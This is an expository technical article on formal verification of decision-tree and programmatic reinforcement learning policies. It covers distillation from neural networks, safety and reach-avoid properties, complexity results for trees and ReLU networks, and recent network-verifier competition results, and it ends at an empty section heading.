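# Formal verification of decision-tree and programmatic reinforcement learning policies

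## Policies, environments and what it means to verify them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps the state of an environment to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and developers usually judge it by its average reward over a number of trial runs. Formal verification is stricter because it requires a mathematical proof that the policy, acting in a given model of its environment, has some property (the robot never hits the wall, the pole never falls) from every start state in a given set.

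Such proofs are hard to obtain for neural networks, so many researchers work with decision trees and short programs. These can imitate a trained network, replace it, or serve as a fallback while it runs. If the tree or program is of modest size, a proof can handle it branch by branch.

### The closed loop

A state is a list of numbers that describes the environment at one moment. In cart-pole, a standard benchmark, a cart on a track has to keep a hinged pole upright, and the state has four entries: cart position $x$, cart velocity $v$, pole angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$. An action is whatever the policy may do at that moment, here a push to one side or the other. The dynamics are a function $f$ that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Feeding the policy's own choice into $f$ gives the closed loop,

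$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)),$$

in which policy and environment each determine the other's next input. If chance plays no part, the start state fixes the whole trajectory. In a random environment, a probability distribution over next states takes the place of $f$.

A proof about behaviour over time needs a written model of the dynamics, $f$, and holds only for that model. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) had no such model for the Atari game Pong, so they could check only single decisions in that game. They proved their result about whole games for their own simplified version of Pong.

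Physical machines move continuously. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina et al., 2023) therefore models the environment with a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$. The policy reads the state once per control period $\tau$ and holds its action $u$ constant until the next reading. In one example, a quadrotor must stay inside a corridor. It can be inside the corridor at every reading and still leave it briefly between readings, and an analysis of the readings alone would miss this violation.

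### Trees and programs as policies

A decision-tree policy is a binary tree. Each inner node compares one entry of the state with a constant, using a test of the form $x_i \le c$. If the test is true, the computation goes left; otherwise it goes right. The leaf it reaches holds the action. The conference slides of Schilling and colleagues (2023) show a complete cart-pole policy with two tests. If $\theta \le -0.014$, the action is $-1$. Otherwise, the action is $-1$ if $\omega \le -0.201$ and $+1$ if not. The control period is 0.02 seconds.

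Tests of this form are called "axis-aligned" because each one cuts the state space along a plane perpendicular to one axis. (Oblique trees test weighted sums of several entries, so their cuts are slanted.) The path to a leaf is a list of upper and lower bounds on single entries, so the states that reach the leaf form a box, possibly unbounded on some sides. A tree with $L$ leaves divides the state space into $L$ boxes. Within each box the action is constant, so the closed loop reduces to the dynamics under a fixed action. Most methods for verifying trees use this property.

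Bastani and colleagues also use leaves that hold a linear function $\beta^T s$ of the state instead of a constant, so the force can shrink smoothly as the pole nears upright.

A programmatic policy is a short program in a restricted language. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) built theirs from numerical constants, basic operations such as addition and comparison, and commands that read one past observation or accumulate a value over the latest few. The user also supplies a "sketch", a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed if-then-else choices between PID controllers, which compute an action from the current error, its recent sum and its latest change. The accelerator program found by the search moves the engine speed towards 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of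 the track's centre line and towards 0.40 otherwise, with the same three gains (3.97, 0.01 and 48.79) in both branches. The program receives readings from 29 sensors but uses only two.

This policy reads a short history, whereas $\pi$ above reads one state. The difference is mostly one of notation, since the state can be enlarged to include the last few observations. Trees and programs also overlap, since a tree with linear leaves is a program of nested if-then-else statements. A programmatic policy may add memory and richer tests. In a later paper, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) note that programs are easier to verify than networks, but rigorous methods for learning them are harder to design.

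### Distillation

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that refits a tree at every step, and after 200,000 runs it had reached a reward of 104.3 out of 200. The usual alternative is distillation, which trains a neural network first and then fits a tree to its decisions. The network is called the original network here (papers also call it the oracle, expert or teacher), and the tree is called the surrogate. The procedure starts by running the original network and recording each state together with the action chosen there. A standard tree-fitting algorithm, CART, fits a first tree to these pairs. That tree's mistakes lead it into states that the original network never visited. The next round therefore runs the tree, labels each state it reaches with the action the original network would choose, adds these labelled states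 to the data and fits a new tree. After a number of rounds, the procedure keeps the best tree.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to existing networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, copying the network only on states the network visits did worse than relabelling, which uses the network's actions for states the surrogate visits. Verma and colleagues (2018) explain why with a driving example. A half-finished program may steer the car into a wall, but the network never does, so data recorded from the network alone doesn't show what to do in that situation.

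VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, adds a second idea. In many states a wrong action costs almost nothing, while in a few it loses the game. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that follows if the original network takes action $a$ in state $s$ and its own choices afterwards, and let $V(s)$ be the total when it makes its own choice from the start. VIPER resamples the recorded states in proportion to

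$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the loss from the worst possible action in $s$. The tree then spends its branches where errors are expensive. For a perfect score in Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, and the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967. Since a larger tree takes longer to verify, the weighting matters for proofs as well as for reward.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a small example in which agreement with the original network is a misleading measure of a policy's quality. One policy matches the network in every state but one and gets no reward, because that state is the only one where it could turn towards the reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and gets nearly the maximum. "Fidelity", a common measure of distillation quality, has the same weakness. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*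 (2026) fits its trees to 100,000 state-action pairs and defines fidelity as the share of 20,000 held-out states in which tree and network choose the same action. A fidelity of 99 per cent would not show in which states they disagree.

A surrogate may also perform worse than the network it imitates. In the experiments of Kohler and colleagues, surrogates almost always matched the network on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short of it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids this loss by converting a network controller into an exactly equivalent tree, and describes distillation as giving up some fidelity to make verification easier. Even if the network is safe, a surrogate that imitates it may not be, so the surrogate needs its own proof.

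### Five properties to prove

The simplest property concerns one decision. Let $X$ be a set of states and $B$ a set of actions that would be wrong there:

$$\forall s \in X:\ \pi(s) \notin B.$$

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, illustrate this kind of property with a robot that has an obstacle directly ahead. $X$ contains every sensor reading that bounded noise could produce there, and $B$ contains the action "forward". Robustness has the same form, requiring the policy to choose the same action at every state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a state $s_0$ as it does at $s_0$. The formula does not include the dynamics $f$, so one can check it without a model of the environment, but the check does not determine where the action leads. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at each step and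 still come to harm as small errors build up over a long run.

Safety up to a horizon $n$ is a statement about trajectories. With $S_0$ for the start states and $E$ for the unsafe ones, it reads

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0\ \ \forall t \le n:\ s_t \notin E.$$

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) verified six cart-pole policies with near-perfect reward. They let all four entries of the start state vary between $-0.05$ and $0.05$, counted a state as unsafe if the cart was more than 2.4 from the centre or the pole more than 0.2094 radians from upright, and set the horizon to $n = 200$ steps. The result can depend on the choice of $n$. All six policies were provably safe for the first 10 steps, the horizon Bastani and colleagues had used in their cart-pole proof. None was proved safe for 200 steps, and König and colleagues found actual failures before step 200 for two of them.

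Safety forever replaces $t \le n$ by $t \ge 0$. Checking one step after another can never finish the job by itself, so a proof needs a shortcut, and the usual one is an inductive invariant: a set $I$ of states with

$$S_0 \subseteq I, \qquad I \cap E = \emptyset, \qquad s \in I \Rightarrow f(s, \pi(s)) \in I.$$

The closed loop is safe at every step if there is a set of states $I$, called an inductive invariant, such that the loop starts inside $I$, a step from $I$ always ends in $I$, and $I$ contains no unsafe states. Checking these conditions requires reasoning about at most one step at a time. Finding $I$ is the hard part. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) search for the program and its invariant together in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*.

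A parked car is safe, and useless. The reach-avoid property therefore demands progress as well: every trajectory must enter a goal set $G$ by a deadline $T$ and must keep out of $E$ until it does,

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0\ \ \exists t^* \le T:\ s_{t^*} \in G \ \text{ and }\ \forall t \le t^*:\ s_t \notin E.$$

For the quadrotor of Schilling and colleagues, $G$ is an area at the far end of the corridor, $E$ is everything outside the corridor, and the deadline is 30 control periods. If no state is unsafe, the policy only has to reach $G$ by the deadline. In the mountain-car task, for example, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and König and colleagues require only that it reach the hilltop within 200 steps.

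Stability comes from control theory and has no deadline. The closed loop is stable at a target state, by convention $0$, if a region $U$ around the target exists such that

$$\forall s_0 \in U:\ \lim_{t \to \infty} s_t = 0.$$

$U$ is the region of attraction. To prove stability, one usually finds a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory in $U$. Neither stability nor safety implies the other. A pole that sways within its limits forever is safe but never settles, and a trajectory can pass through unsafe states before converging to the target.

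### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single number as its state is small enough to work through by hand, and it will serve as the running example. Its dynamics are

$$x' = 0.9x + a,$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The policy is a tree with one test and two constant leaves: $a = +0.5$ if $x \le 0$, and $a = -0.5$ otherwise. Substituting the tree into the dynamics gives the closed loop

$$x' = \begin{cases} 0.9x + 0.5 & \text{if } x \le 0,\\ 0.9x - 0.5 & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

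The start states form the interval $[-1, 1]$, and a state is unsafe if $|x| > 1$. From $x = 0.4$, the tree selects $-0.5$ and the next state is $0.36 - 0.5 = -0.14$. At $-0.14$ the test has the opposite result, so the tree selects $0.5$ and the next state is $-0.126 + 0.5 = 0.374$.

### Verdicts and what they are worth

A counterexample is a concrete state or trajectory that violates the property, and one is enough to refute it. A verification method is sound if every policy it declares safe is safe. It is complete if it also produces a proof or a counterexample for every policy. No method can be complete in general for the unbounded properties, and sound but incomplete methods are common in practice.

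Many verification methods work with the reachable set, which contains all states that the closed loop can enter from $S_0$. Computing this set exactly is often impossible, so they compute an over-approximation, a larger set of simple shape that is guaranteed to contain it. If the over-approximation does not overlap $E$, neither does the reachable set, which proves the system safe. If it does overlap $E$, the verdict "unsafe" may be a false alarm, because the closed loop may never enter the states in the overlap. A simulated run that reaches $E$ confirms the verdict, but runs that avoid $E$ do not refute it, however many there are. These methods can also lose precision at several steps, so Schilling and colleagues prove that theirs is relatively complete, meaning that if the steps for the tree and for the dynamics are exact, the algorithm that combines them adds no error.

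Another approach uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. The formula describes a start state in $S_0$, the steps of the closed loop and a violation of the property, all joined by "and". Any values that satisfy it are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exist, the property holds. Kohler and colleagues give a one-decision version for a simulated moon lander, in which the solver checks whether there is a state close to the ground where the policy fires towards the ground. They add that the solver checks only the properties it is given, and nobody yet knows how to write a list of properties that covers every risk.

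### Why not test the network instead?

Testing is easy and needs no model of the dynamics beyond a simulator, but it can miss rare failures. König and colleagues distilled 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and simulated each from up to $10^8$ random start states. For 20 of the trees, they found a run that fails before step 200. One of these trees had an average reward of at least 490 out of 500 and failed from only 12 of the $10^8$ starts. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure, and a 95 per cent chance would require some 25 million episodes. The cart-pole reward measures safety directly, by counting the steps before the first unsafe state, but a few failures barely change an average over thousands of good runs.

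These were trees, which shows that a compact policy's failures can be as hard to notice as any other's. The advantage of a compact policy is that a verifier can search all of its start states at once. This is also possible for a network in principle, but checking even one of a network's decisions is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the network's size.

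## Checking a single decision in a tree and in a ReLU network

The simplest of the five properties concerns a single decision and requires that no state in a region $X$ triggers an action from a forbidden set $B$. For a decision tree, a verifier can check this with a few comparisons per leaf. For a neural network, the same check is NP-complete, although network verifiers have improved greatly since they were first compared with trees in 2018.

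### One box per leaf

Suppose that $X$ is a box, so every entry $x_i$ of the state has a lower limit $a_i$ and an upper limit $b_i$. In an axis-aligned tree, each leaf's box likewise has limits $l_i < x_i \le u_i$. The verifier takes every leaf whose action is in $B$ and intersects its box with $X$. The two overlap exactly when

$$l_i < b_i \ \text{ and }\ a_i \le u_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

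If no forbidden leaf overlaps $X$, the property holds. Otherwise any state in the overlap is a counterexample, so the method is sound and complete. Checking a tree with $L$ leaves over states with $d$ entries takes at most $2Ld$ comparisons.

The two-test cart-pole tree of Schilling and colleagues illustrates the procedure. It selects $-1$ if $\theta \le -0.014$ or $\omega \le -0.201$, and $+1$ otherwise. Let $X$ contain all states with $\theta$ between 0 and 0.05 and $\omega$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. In these states the pole leans slightly to the positive side or is upright, and a push of $-1$ would make the lean worse, so $B = \{-1\}$. The first forbidden leaf requires $\theta \le -0.014$, but $\theta$ is at least 0 in $X$. The second requires $\omega \le -0.201$, but $\omega$ is at least $-0.1$ in $X$. Both intersections are therefore empty, which proves the property for every cart position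 and velocity.

If $X$ extends down to $\omega = -0.3$, the second leaf overlaps $X$, and $\theta = 0.02$, $\omega = -0.25$ is a counterexample. Pushing that way may still be correct, since the pole is already swinging back fast. The check finds states that violate the property as written, and this property is probably too crude.

If the region $X$ has slanted sides or the tree is oblique, the intersection of a leaf with $X$ is a polyhedron, and the verifier solves one linear program per leaf to check whether the intersection is empty. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the total running time stays polynomial in the size of the tree.

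### How far the state can move before the action changes

A robustness check finds the largest $\varepsilon$ such that no disturbance smaller than $\varepsilon$ to a given state $s_0$ changes the action. The usual measure of a disturbance is the maximum norm, the largest change in any single entry of the state.

Take a leaf with a different action from the one chosen at $s_0$. In entry $i$, the gap between $s_0$ and the leaf's box is

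$$g_i = \max(0,\ l_i - s_{0,i},\ s_{0,i} - u_i),$$

which is zero if the entry already lies within the leaf's limits. The maximum norm allows all entries to change at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. The state can therefore get to the box as soon as $\varepsilon$ covers the largest gap, and the distance to the leaf is $\max_i g_i$. The robustness radius is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action:

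$$\varepsilon(s_0) = \min_{\ell:\ a_\ell \ne \pi(s_0)} \ \max_i\ g_i(\ell).$$

For example, let a leaf contain the points with $x \le 2$ and $y > 3$, and let the state be $(3, 1)$. To enter the leaf, $x$ has to fall by 1 and $y$ has to rise by 2. The gaps are 1 and 2, so the distance is 2. (A change of exactly 2 leads to $y = 3$, which is just outside the leaf. Whether the boundary belongs to the leaf depends on which side of the test has the equals sign.)

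With the pole upright and everything at rest, the cart-pole tree selects $+1$. The two leaves with action $-1$ are 0.014 and 0.201 away, so the radius is 0.014, or about 0.8 degrees if only the angle changes. However, the maximum norm puts radians, metres and metres per second on one scale, so the radius is more meaningful if one first divides each entry by its sensor's accuracy.

Bastani and colleagues calculate the same distance by solving a linear program for each leaf. Its variables are a state $s$ and a number $\varepsilon$. The state must pass every test on the path to the leaf, and each of its entries must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding entry of $s_0$. Their paper prints this as a maximisation of $\varepsilon$, which has no finite answer because a larger $\varepsilon$ only loosens the constraints. Finding the closest point requires minimising $\varepsilon$, and the program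 they ran must have done so, since the radii in their experiment are finite. The printed constraint also gives the threshold the wrong sign on right-hand branches. For an axis-aligned tree, the formula above gives the distance directly, without a linear program.

### Why the same question is hard for a network

Most policy networks consist of layers of ReLU units. Each unit computes $z$, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The unit is on if $z$ is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and checking a single decision becomes a linear program, as it is for a single leaf of a tree. But $k$ units have up to $2^k$ on/off patterns, and the states in a region $X$ can produce a great many of them.

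A cleverer method might avoid going through the patterns. There is strong evidence that no such method is fast on every network, because ReLU units can encode logical formulas. A standard hard problem, 3-SAT, starts from a formula such as

$$(X_0 \lor X_1 \lor X_2) \land (\lnot X_0 \lor X_1 \lor \lnot X_2) \land (\lnot X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3)$$

and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the brackets, called clauses. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would also give a polynomial-time algorithm for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

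Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work through the encoding with this formula. Each variable becomes one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. A negated variable becomes $1 - x_i$. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be the three values in a clause. The unit

$$\text{ReLU}(1 - p - q - r)$$

is off if at least one of them is 1, and outputs 1 if all three are 0. It works as an alarm for a violated clause.

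Inputs to a network can also be fractions, and this would ruin the encoding. If every input is $\tfrac12$, the values in each clause add up to $\tfrac32$, so all the alarms are off, even for a formula that contradicts itself. Two more units per input solve the problem. The sum $\text{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_i) + \text{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac12)$ equals $|x_i - \tfrac12|$, and between 0 and 1 it reaches its maximum of $\tfrac12$ only at the two ends. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the network is

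$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{ReLU}(1 - p_j - q_j - r_j).$$

The first sum is at most $n/2$, with equality only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative. $N$ can therefore reach $n/2$ if and only if the formula has a solution. The example has four variables and three clauses, so the network has 11 ReLU units and the target is 2. With $X_1$ and $X_2$ true and the others false, the output is $2 - 0 = 2$. With only $X_1$ true, the third clause fails and the output is $2 - 1 = 1$. With all inputs at $\tfrac12$, the output is 0.

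To turn this into a policy, let $N$ be the score of a forbidden action and the constant $n/2$ the score of a permitted one, with ties going to the forbidden action. Some state with every entry between 0 and 1 then triggers the forbidden action if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast, exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

Katz and colleagues, who built the Reluplex network verifier, announced the NP-completeness result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the proof, though not in the claim. In one half, a device meant to force inputs to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between. In the other, Katz and colleagues tried to show that solutions are easy to check by guessing an input and running the network on it. This fails if the input might need an enormous number of digits, and they gave no limit. Sälzer and Lange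 instead guess the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, then use a linear program to find an input of limited length.

The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and also for networks whose weights and constants all come from three values (one negative, one positive and zero). It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed upper limit, because that also limits the number of activation patterns.

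### Several trees voting

Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees. This usually makes them more accurate than a single tree, but they lose its main advantage for verification. Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that this kind of question is hard for tree ensembles, and a short construction shows why.

A 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a sum of small trees, one per clause, with $x_i > \tfrac12$ read as "true". Each tree tests its clause's three variables in turn, outputting 1 as soon as one satisfies the clause and 0 if none does, so it has three tests and four leaves. The sum over all $m$ trees is $m$ exactly when every clause holds, so deciding whether any state gives a sum of $m$ is the same as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. Fractional inputs don't affect this, because the trees apply their own thresholds. The encoding also works for majority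 voting if we add $m - 1$ trees that always vote against the forbidden action, since that action then wins only if all $m$ clause trees vote for it.

A verifier can check a single tree one leaf at a time, because each state ends in one leaf. In an ensemble, each state ends in one leaf of every tree, and the action depends on the combination. Ten trees with 100 leaves each have 1,000 leaves in total but up to $10^{20}$ combinations. Many combinations are empty because their leaves' boxes do not overlap, but in the worst case a verifier must still search a very large number of them. Verifying an ensemble policy therefore requires much the same search methods as verifying a network.

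### The 2018 comparison

Bastani and colleagues measured the difference on Atari Pong. They computed the robustness radius of their 769-node tree at five random states. Each computation took just under 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the radii lay between 0.5 and 2.8. They then ran Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, on the network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

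VIPER distilled the tree from a network that reads screen images, while Reluplex analysed a separate network, trained for the purpose on a short list of positions and speeds. Reluplex was also at a disadvantage because it can only decide whether a given $\varepsilon$ is safe. Bastani and colleagues called it four times per state to narrow the radius down to within 0.1, while the tree calculation was accurate to $10^{-5}$. The tree's time, however, was far from the best possible. A binary tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, and with seven state entries the direct formula needs only a few thousand simple operations, which take far less than a second.

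Five states and one network are too few to estimate how large the gap usually is. Checking the network took an unpredictable amount of time, from 12 seconds to more than an hour for the same kind of query.

### What network verifiers can do now

Current tools are much faster than Reluplex was. Most of the leading ones combine two ideas, bound propagation and branch and bound.

Bound propagation calculates limits on every unit's output over the whole region $X$, layer by layer. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and two units, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, and the property to prove is that their sum, $|x|$, never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation limits the sum to 2, which is too loose to prove the property. Branch and bound splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part. The first unit outputs 0 when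 $x \le 0$ and the second outputs 0 when $x \ge 0$, so the limit on the sum drops to 1 on each half, which proves the property.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. If a unit's weighted sum $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the straight line

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

lies on or above the unit's output throughout. In the example, the lines for the two units are $(1 + x)/2$ and $(1 - x)/2$. Added together they give exactly 1, because $x$ cancels out. Bounds of this form preserve some of the relation between the units, and plain intervals lose it.

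The tool α,β-CROWN uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds, then tightens them by gradient ascent. Where the bounds are still too loose, it splits the region or fixes individual units as on or off. The number of splits can grow exponentially, but a unit that is always on or always off in $X$ never needs to be split, and this may be true of most units when the region is small.

An annual competition tests such tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven of them, run on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer cost 150. α,β-CROWN came first. It solved 2,575 of roughly 2,700 problems in the main track, 1,493 of them with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. Its results varied widely from one type of network to another:

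| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft turn advice) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 of 100 |
| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
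| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu networks are the closest to a reinforcement learning policy. Each takes five numbers about two aircraft and selects one of five turn advisories, and the properties rule out certain advisories in certain input regions. In the original experiments, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

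The 3-SAT row shows that a worst-case result may be a poor guide to the difficulty of a particular problem. The organisers generated 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables and translated them into networks with one hidden layer, much as in the construction above. Three tools solved all 100, while another, PyRAT, solved 59. NP-completeness means that no method can be fast on all networks unless P = NP, but tools can still solve many individual networks.

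A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The transformers have fewer than a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, yet α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than a third of the transformer problems. The figures for the transformers and CIFAR-100 exclude the easiest cases, because α,β-CROWN's developers, who had proposed both benchmarks, filtered them out beforehand.

A verifier is a program and may contain mistakes. One benchmark in the competition consists of 50 problems with counterexamples placed where the usual search methods tend to miss them. NeuralSAT, which placed second overall, wrongly reported 12 of these problems as safe, and CORA wrongly reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers also designed the benchmark. Rounding can also affect results. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violate a property on one machine and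 satisfy it on another, and they published a second ranking that tolerates differences of up to $10^{-6}$. The box check for a tree involves no rounding because it only compares stored numbers.

*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) schedules the next competition's results for July 2026 in Lisbon, so the 2025 figures, if anything, underestimate current tools. Marzari and colleagues list α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, among the tools that work directly on trained reinforcement learning policies. A developer who wants a proof about single decisions of a small control network no longer needs to distil the network into a tree first. Checking a tree still has a guaranteed running time and gives the exact robustness radius without a search.

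### The size of the tree

The check is fast only when the tree is small, because its running time is proportional to the number of leaves. Bastani and colleagues repeated the robustness test on the 7,967-node Pong tree trained without VIPER's weighting. It took 36 to 40 seconds per state, about 13 times as long as for the smaller tree. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree of 9,757 nodes that still earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

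Trees become large when the right decision depends on several entries at once. A network can compute a rule such as "push left if $x > y$" with one weighted sum. An axis-aligned tree can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase, and halving the size of the steps doubles the number of leaves. If the slanted boundary involves $d$ entries, halving the steps multiplies the number of leaves by about $2^{d-1}$, or 64 for seven entries. Converting a network exactly into a tree can also produce a large tree, since it may need a separate leaf for each on/off pattern. The check would then take time linear in the size of the tree, but the tree would be exponentially large.

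Checking a single decision is manageable even for a tree with 10,000 nodes. The number of leaves matters much more when checking many steps, because each step can divide one box of states among many leaves.

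## Why safety over time is hard to decide even for a small tree

A proof about a whole run must follow the state from step to step, and complicated dynamics can make this impossible without any help from the policy. For nonlinear systems in general, no algorithm can decide which states are reachable even if nobody is steering. To see how much difficulty the tree itself adds, Schilling and colleagues look at dynamics that do nothing except add the action to the state:

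$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u.$$

Each leaf holds a constant vector $u$ with one entry per state variable. The property is reach-avoid, with start, goal and unsafe sets described by linear inequalities. Even with these restrictions, deciding whether the property holds is PSPACE-complete with a deadline and undecidable without one.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, however long it runs. It includes every problem in NP. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no algorithm, however slow, gives the correct answer for every input.

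### One control step as one machine step

The hardness proof builds a tree that simulates a Turing machine, an abstract device with a tape of symbols, a head positioned over one cell of the tape, and a finite list of internal states. At each step, the symbol under the head and the current state determine which symbol the machine writes there, which state it enters next and whether the head moves left or right. The proof uses a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose head may not leave the stretch of tape holding its input. Deciding whether such a machine accepts a given input is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

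For an input of $n$ symbols, the controlled system has $n + 4$ state variables. Of these, $n + 2$ store the symbols in the tape cells as numbers, including the markers at the two ends. The other two, $x_q$ and $x_p$, store the internal state and the position of the head. The tree tests $x_q$, then $x_p$, then the variable for the cell at that position, so each leaf corresponds to one combination of state, position and symbol. Because these old values are known at the leaf, a constant is enough to turn them into the new ones.

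Schilling and colleagues work through a machine that accepts words beginning with 1. Its internal states are 0 (start), 1 (reject) and 2 (accept), and its symbols are 0, 1, 2 (left marker) and 3 (right marker). For the one-letter word "1", the system starts at

$$(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_q, x_p) = (2, 1, 3, 0, 1).$$

Five tests lead to the leaf for state 0, position 1 and symbol 1, which holds the action $(0, -1, 0, 2, 1)$. Adding this action to the current state gives $(2, 0, 3, 2, 2)$. The machine has overwritten the 1 with a 0, entered the accepting state and moved right. The goal set contains all states with $x_q = 2$, so the run has reached it. In continuous time, the variables pass through all the values in between and might enter the goal set on the way. The construction prevents this by giving the accepting state the highest number.

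This tree has $3 \times 3 \times 4 = 36$ leaves. In general, the number of leaves is the product of the numbers of internal states, cells and symbols. (The paper gives the sum of these numbers as the number of nodes, but the sum is the tree's depth. The product is still polynomial, so the proof holds.) The deadline is the number of configurations the machine can be in, because a machine that has not accepted by then has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. For 10 internal states, 4 symbols and an input of length 20, the tree has 880 leaves and the deadline is about $3.9 \times 10^{15}$ steps.

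The theorem also establishes that polynomial memory is enough. An algorithm can guess a start state and follow its trajectory, storing only the current state and a step counter, and Savitch's 1970 theorem lets a systematic search replace the guessing while still using only polynomial memory. The proof sketch in the paper does not bound how many digits the guessed state may need, which is the gap that Sälzer and Lange found in the older proof for networks. The gap is easy to close for these dynamics. The state at every step is the start state plus a sum of leaf actions, so in discrete time each condition along the trajectory is a linear inequality on the start state with reasonably short numbers. If such a set of inequalities has a solution, it has a short one.

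### Without a deadline

For the unbounded case, the tree runs a two-counter machine, which has two counters holding non-negative whole numbers and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, jumps to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stops the machine. Two-counter machines are very slow, but they can compute anything a Turing machine can, because a counter has no upper limit and can store a whole tape as one number.

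Three state variables are enough, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the counters and $x_{pc}$ for the number of the current instruction. Consider this program:

1. Add 1 to the first counter.
2. If the second counter is zero, go to instruction 1.
3. Stop.

The tree tests $x_{pc} \le 1$ and $x_{pc} \le 2$ to find the instruction. Instruction 1 is a leaf with the action $(1, 0, 1)$. Instruction 2 also tests $x_2 \le 0$, and its action is $(0, 0, -1)$ if the test is true and $(0, 0, 1)$ if not. Instruction 3 is a leaf that subtracts 3 from $x_{pc}$. The goal is $x_{pc} = 0$. From $(0, 0, 1)$ the system moves to $(1, 0, 2)$, $(1, 0, 1)$, $(2, 0, 2)$ and so on. It never reaches the goal because no instruction changes the second counter.

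Whether a run reaches the goal is easy to see for a tree with three tests. But a method that answered correctly for every such tree could also decide whether any given computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Simulation will eventually confirm every run that reaches the goal, but no method can recognise all the runs that never do.

The problem remains undecidable even if the tree is kept small. Some counter machines are universal, meaning that a fixed list of instructions can run any program encoded as the starting value of a counter. So there is a single tree over three variables for which no algorithm can decide which start states lead to the goal.

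The proof depends on counters that can grow without bound. If leaving some fixed box counts as an error, the problem becomes decidable for these dynamics. For example, if every entry of every leaf's action is a multiple of 0.01, a trajectory visits only points on a grid with that spacing. The box contains finitely many of these points, so a trajectory that stays inside must eventually repeat a state. Checking as many steps as there are grid points in the box is therefore enough to decide safety for all future steps, although the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

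### How one writes the horizon

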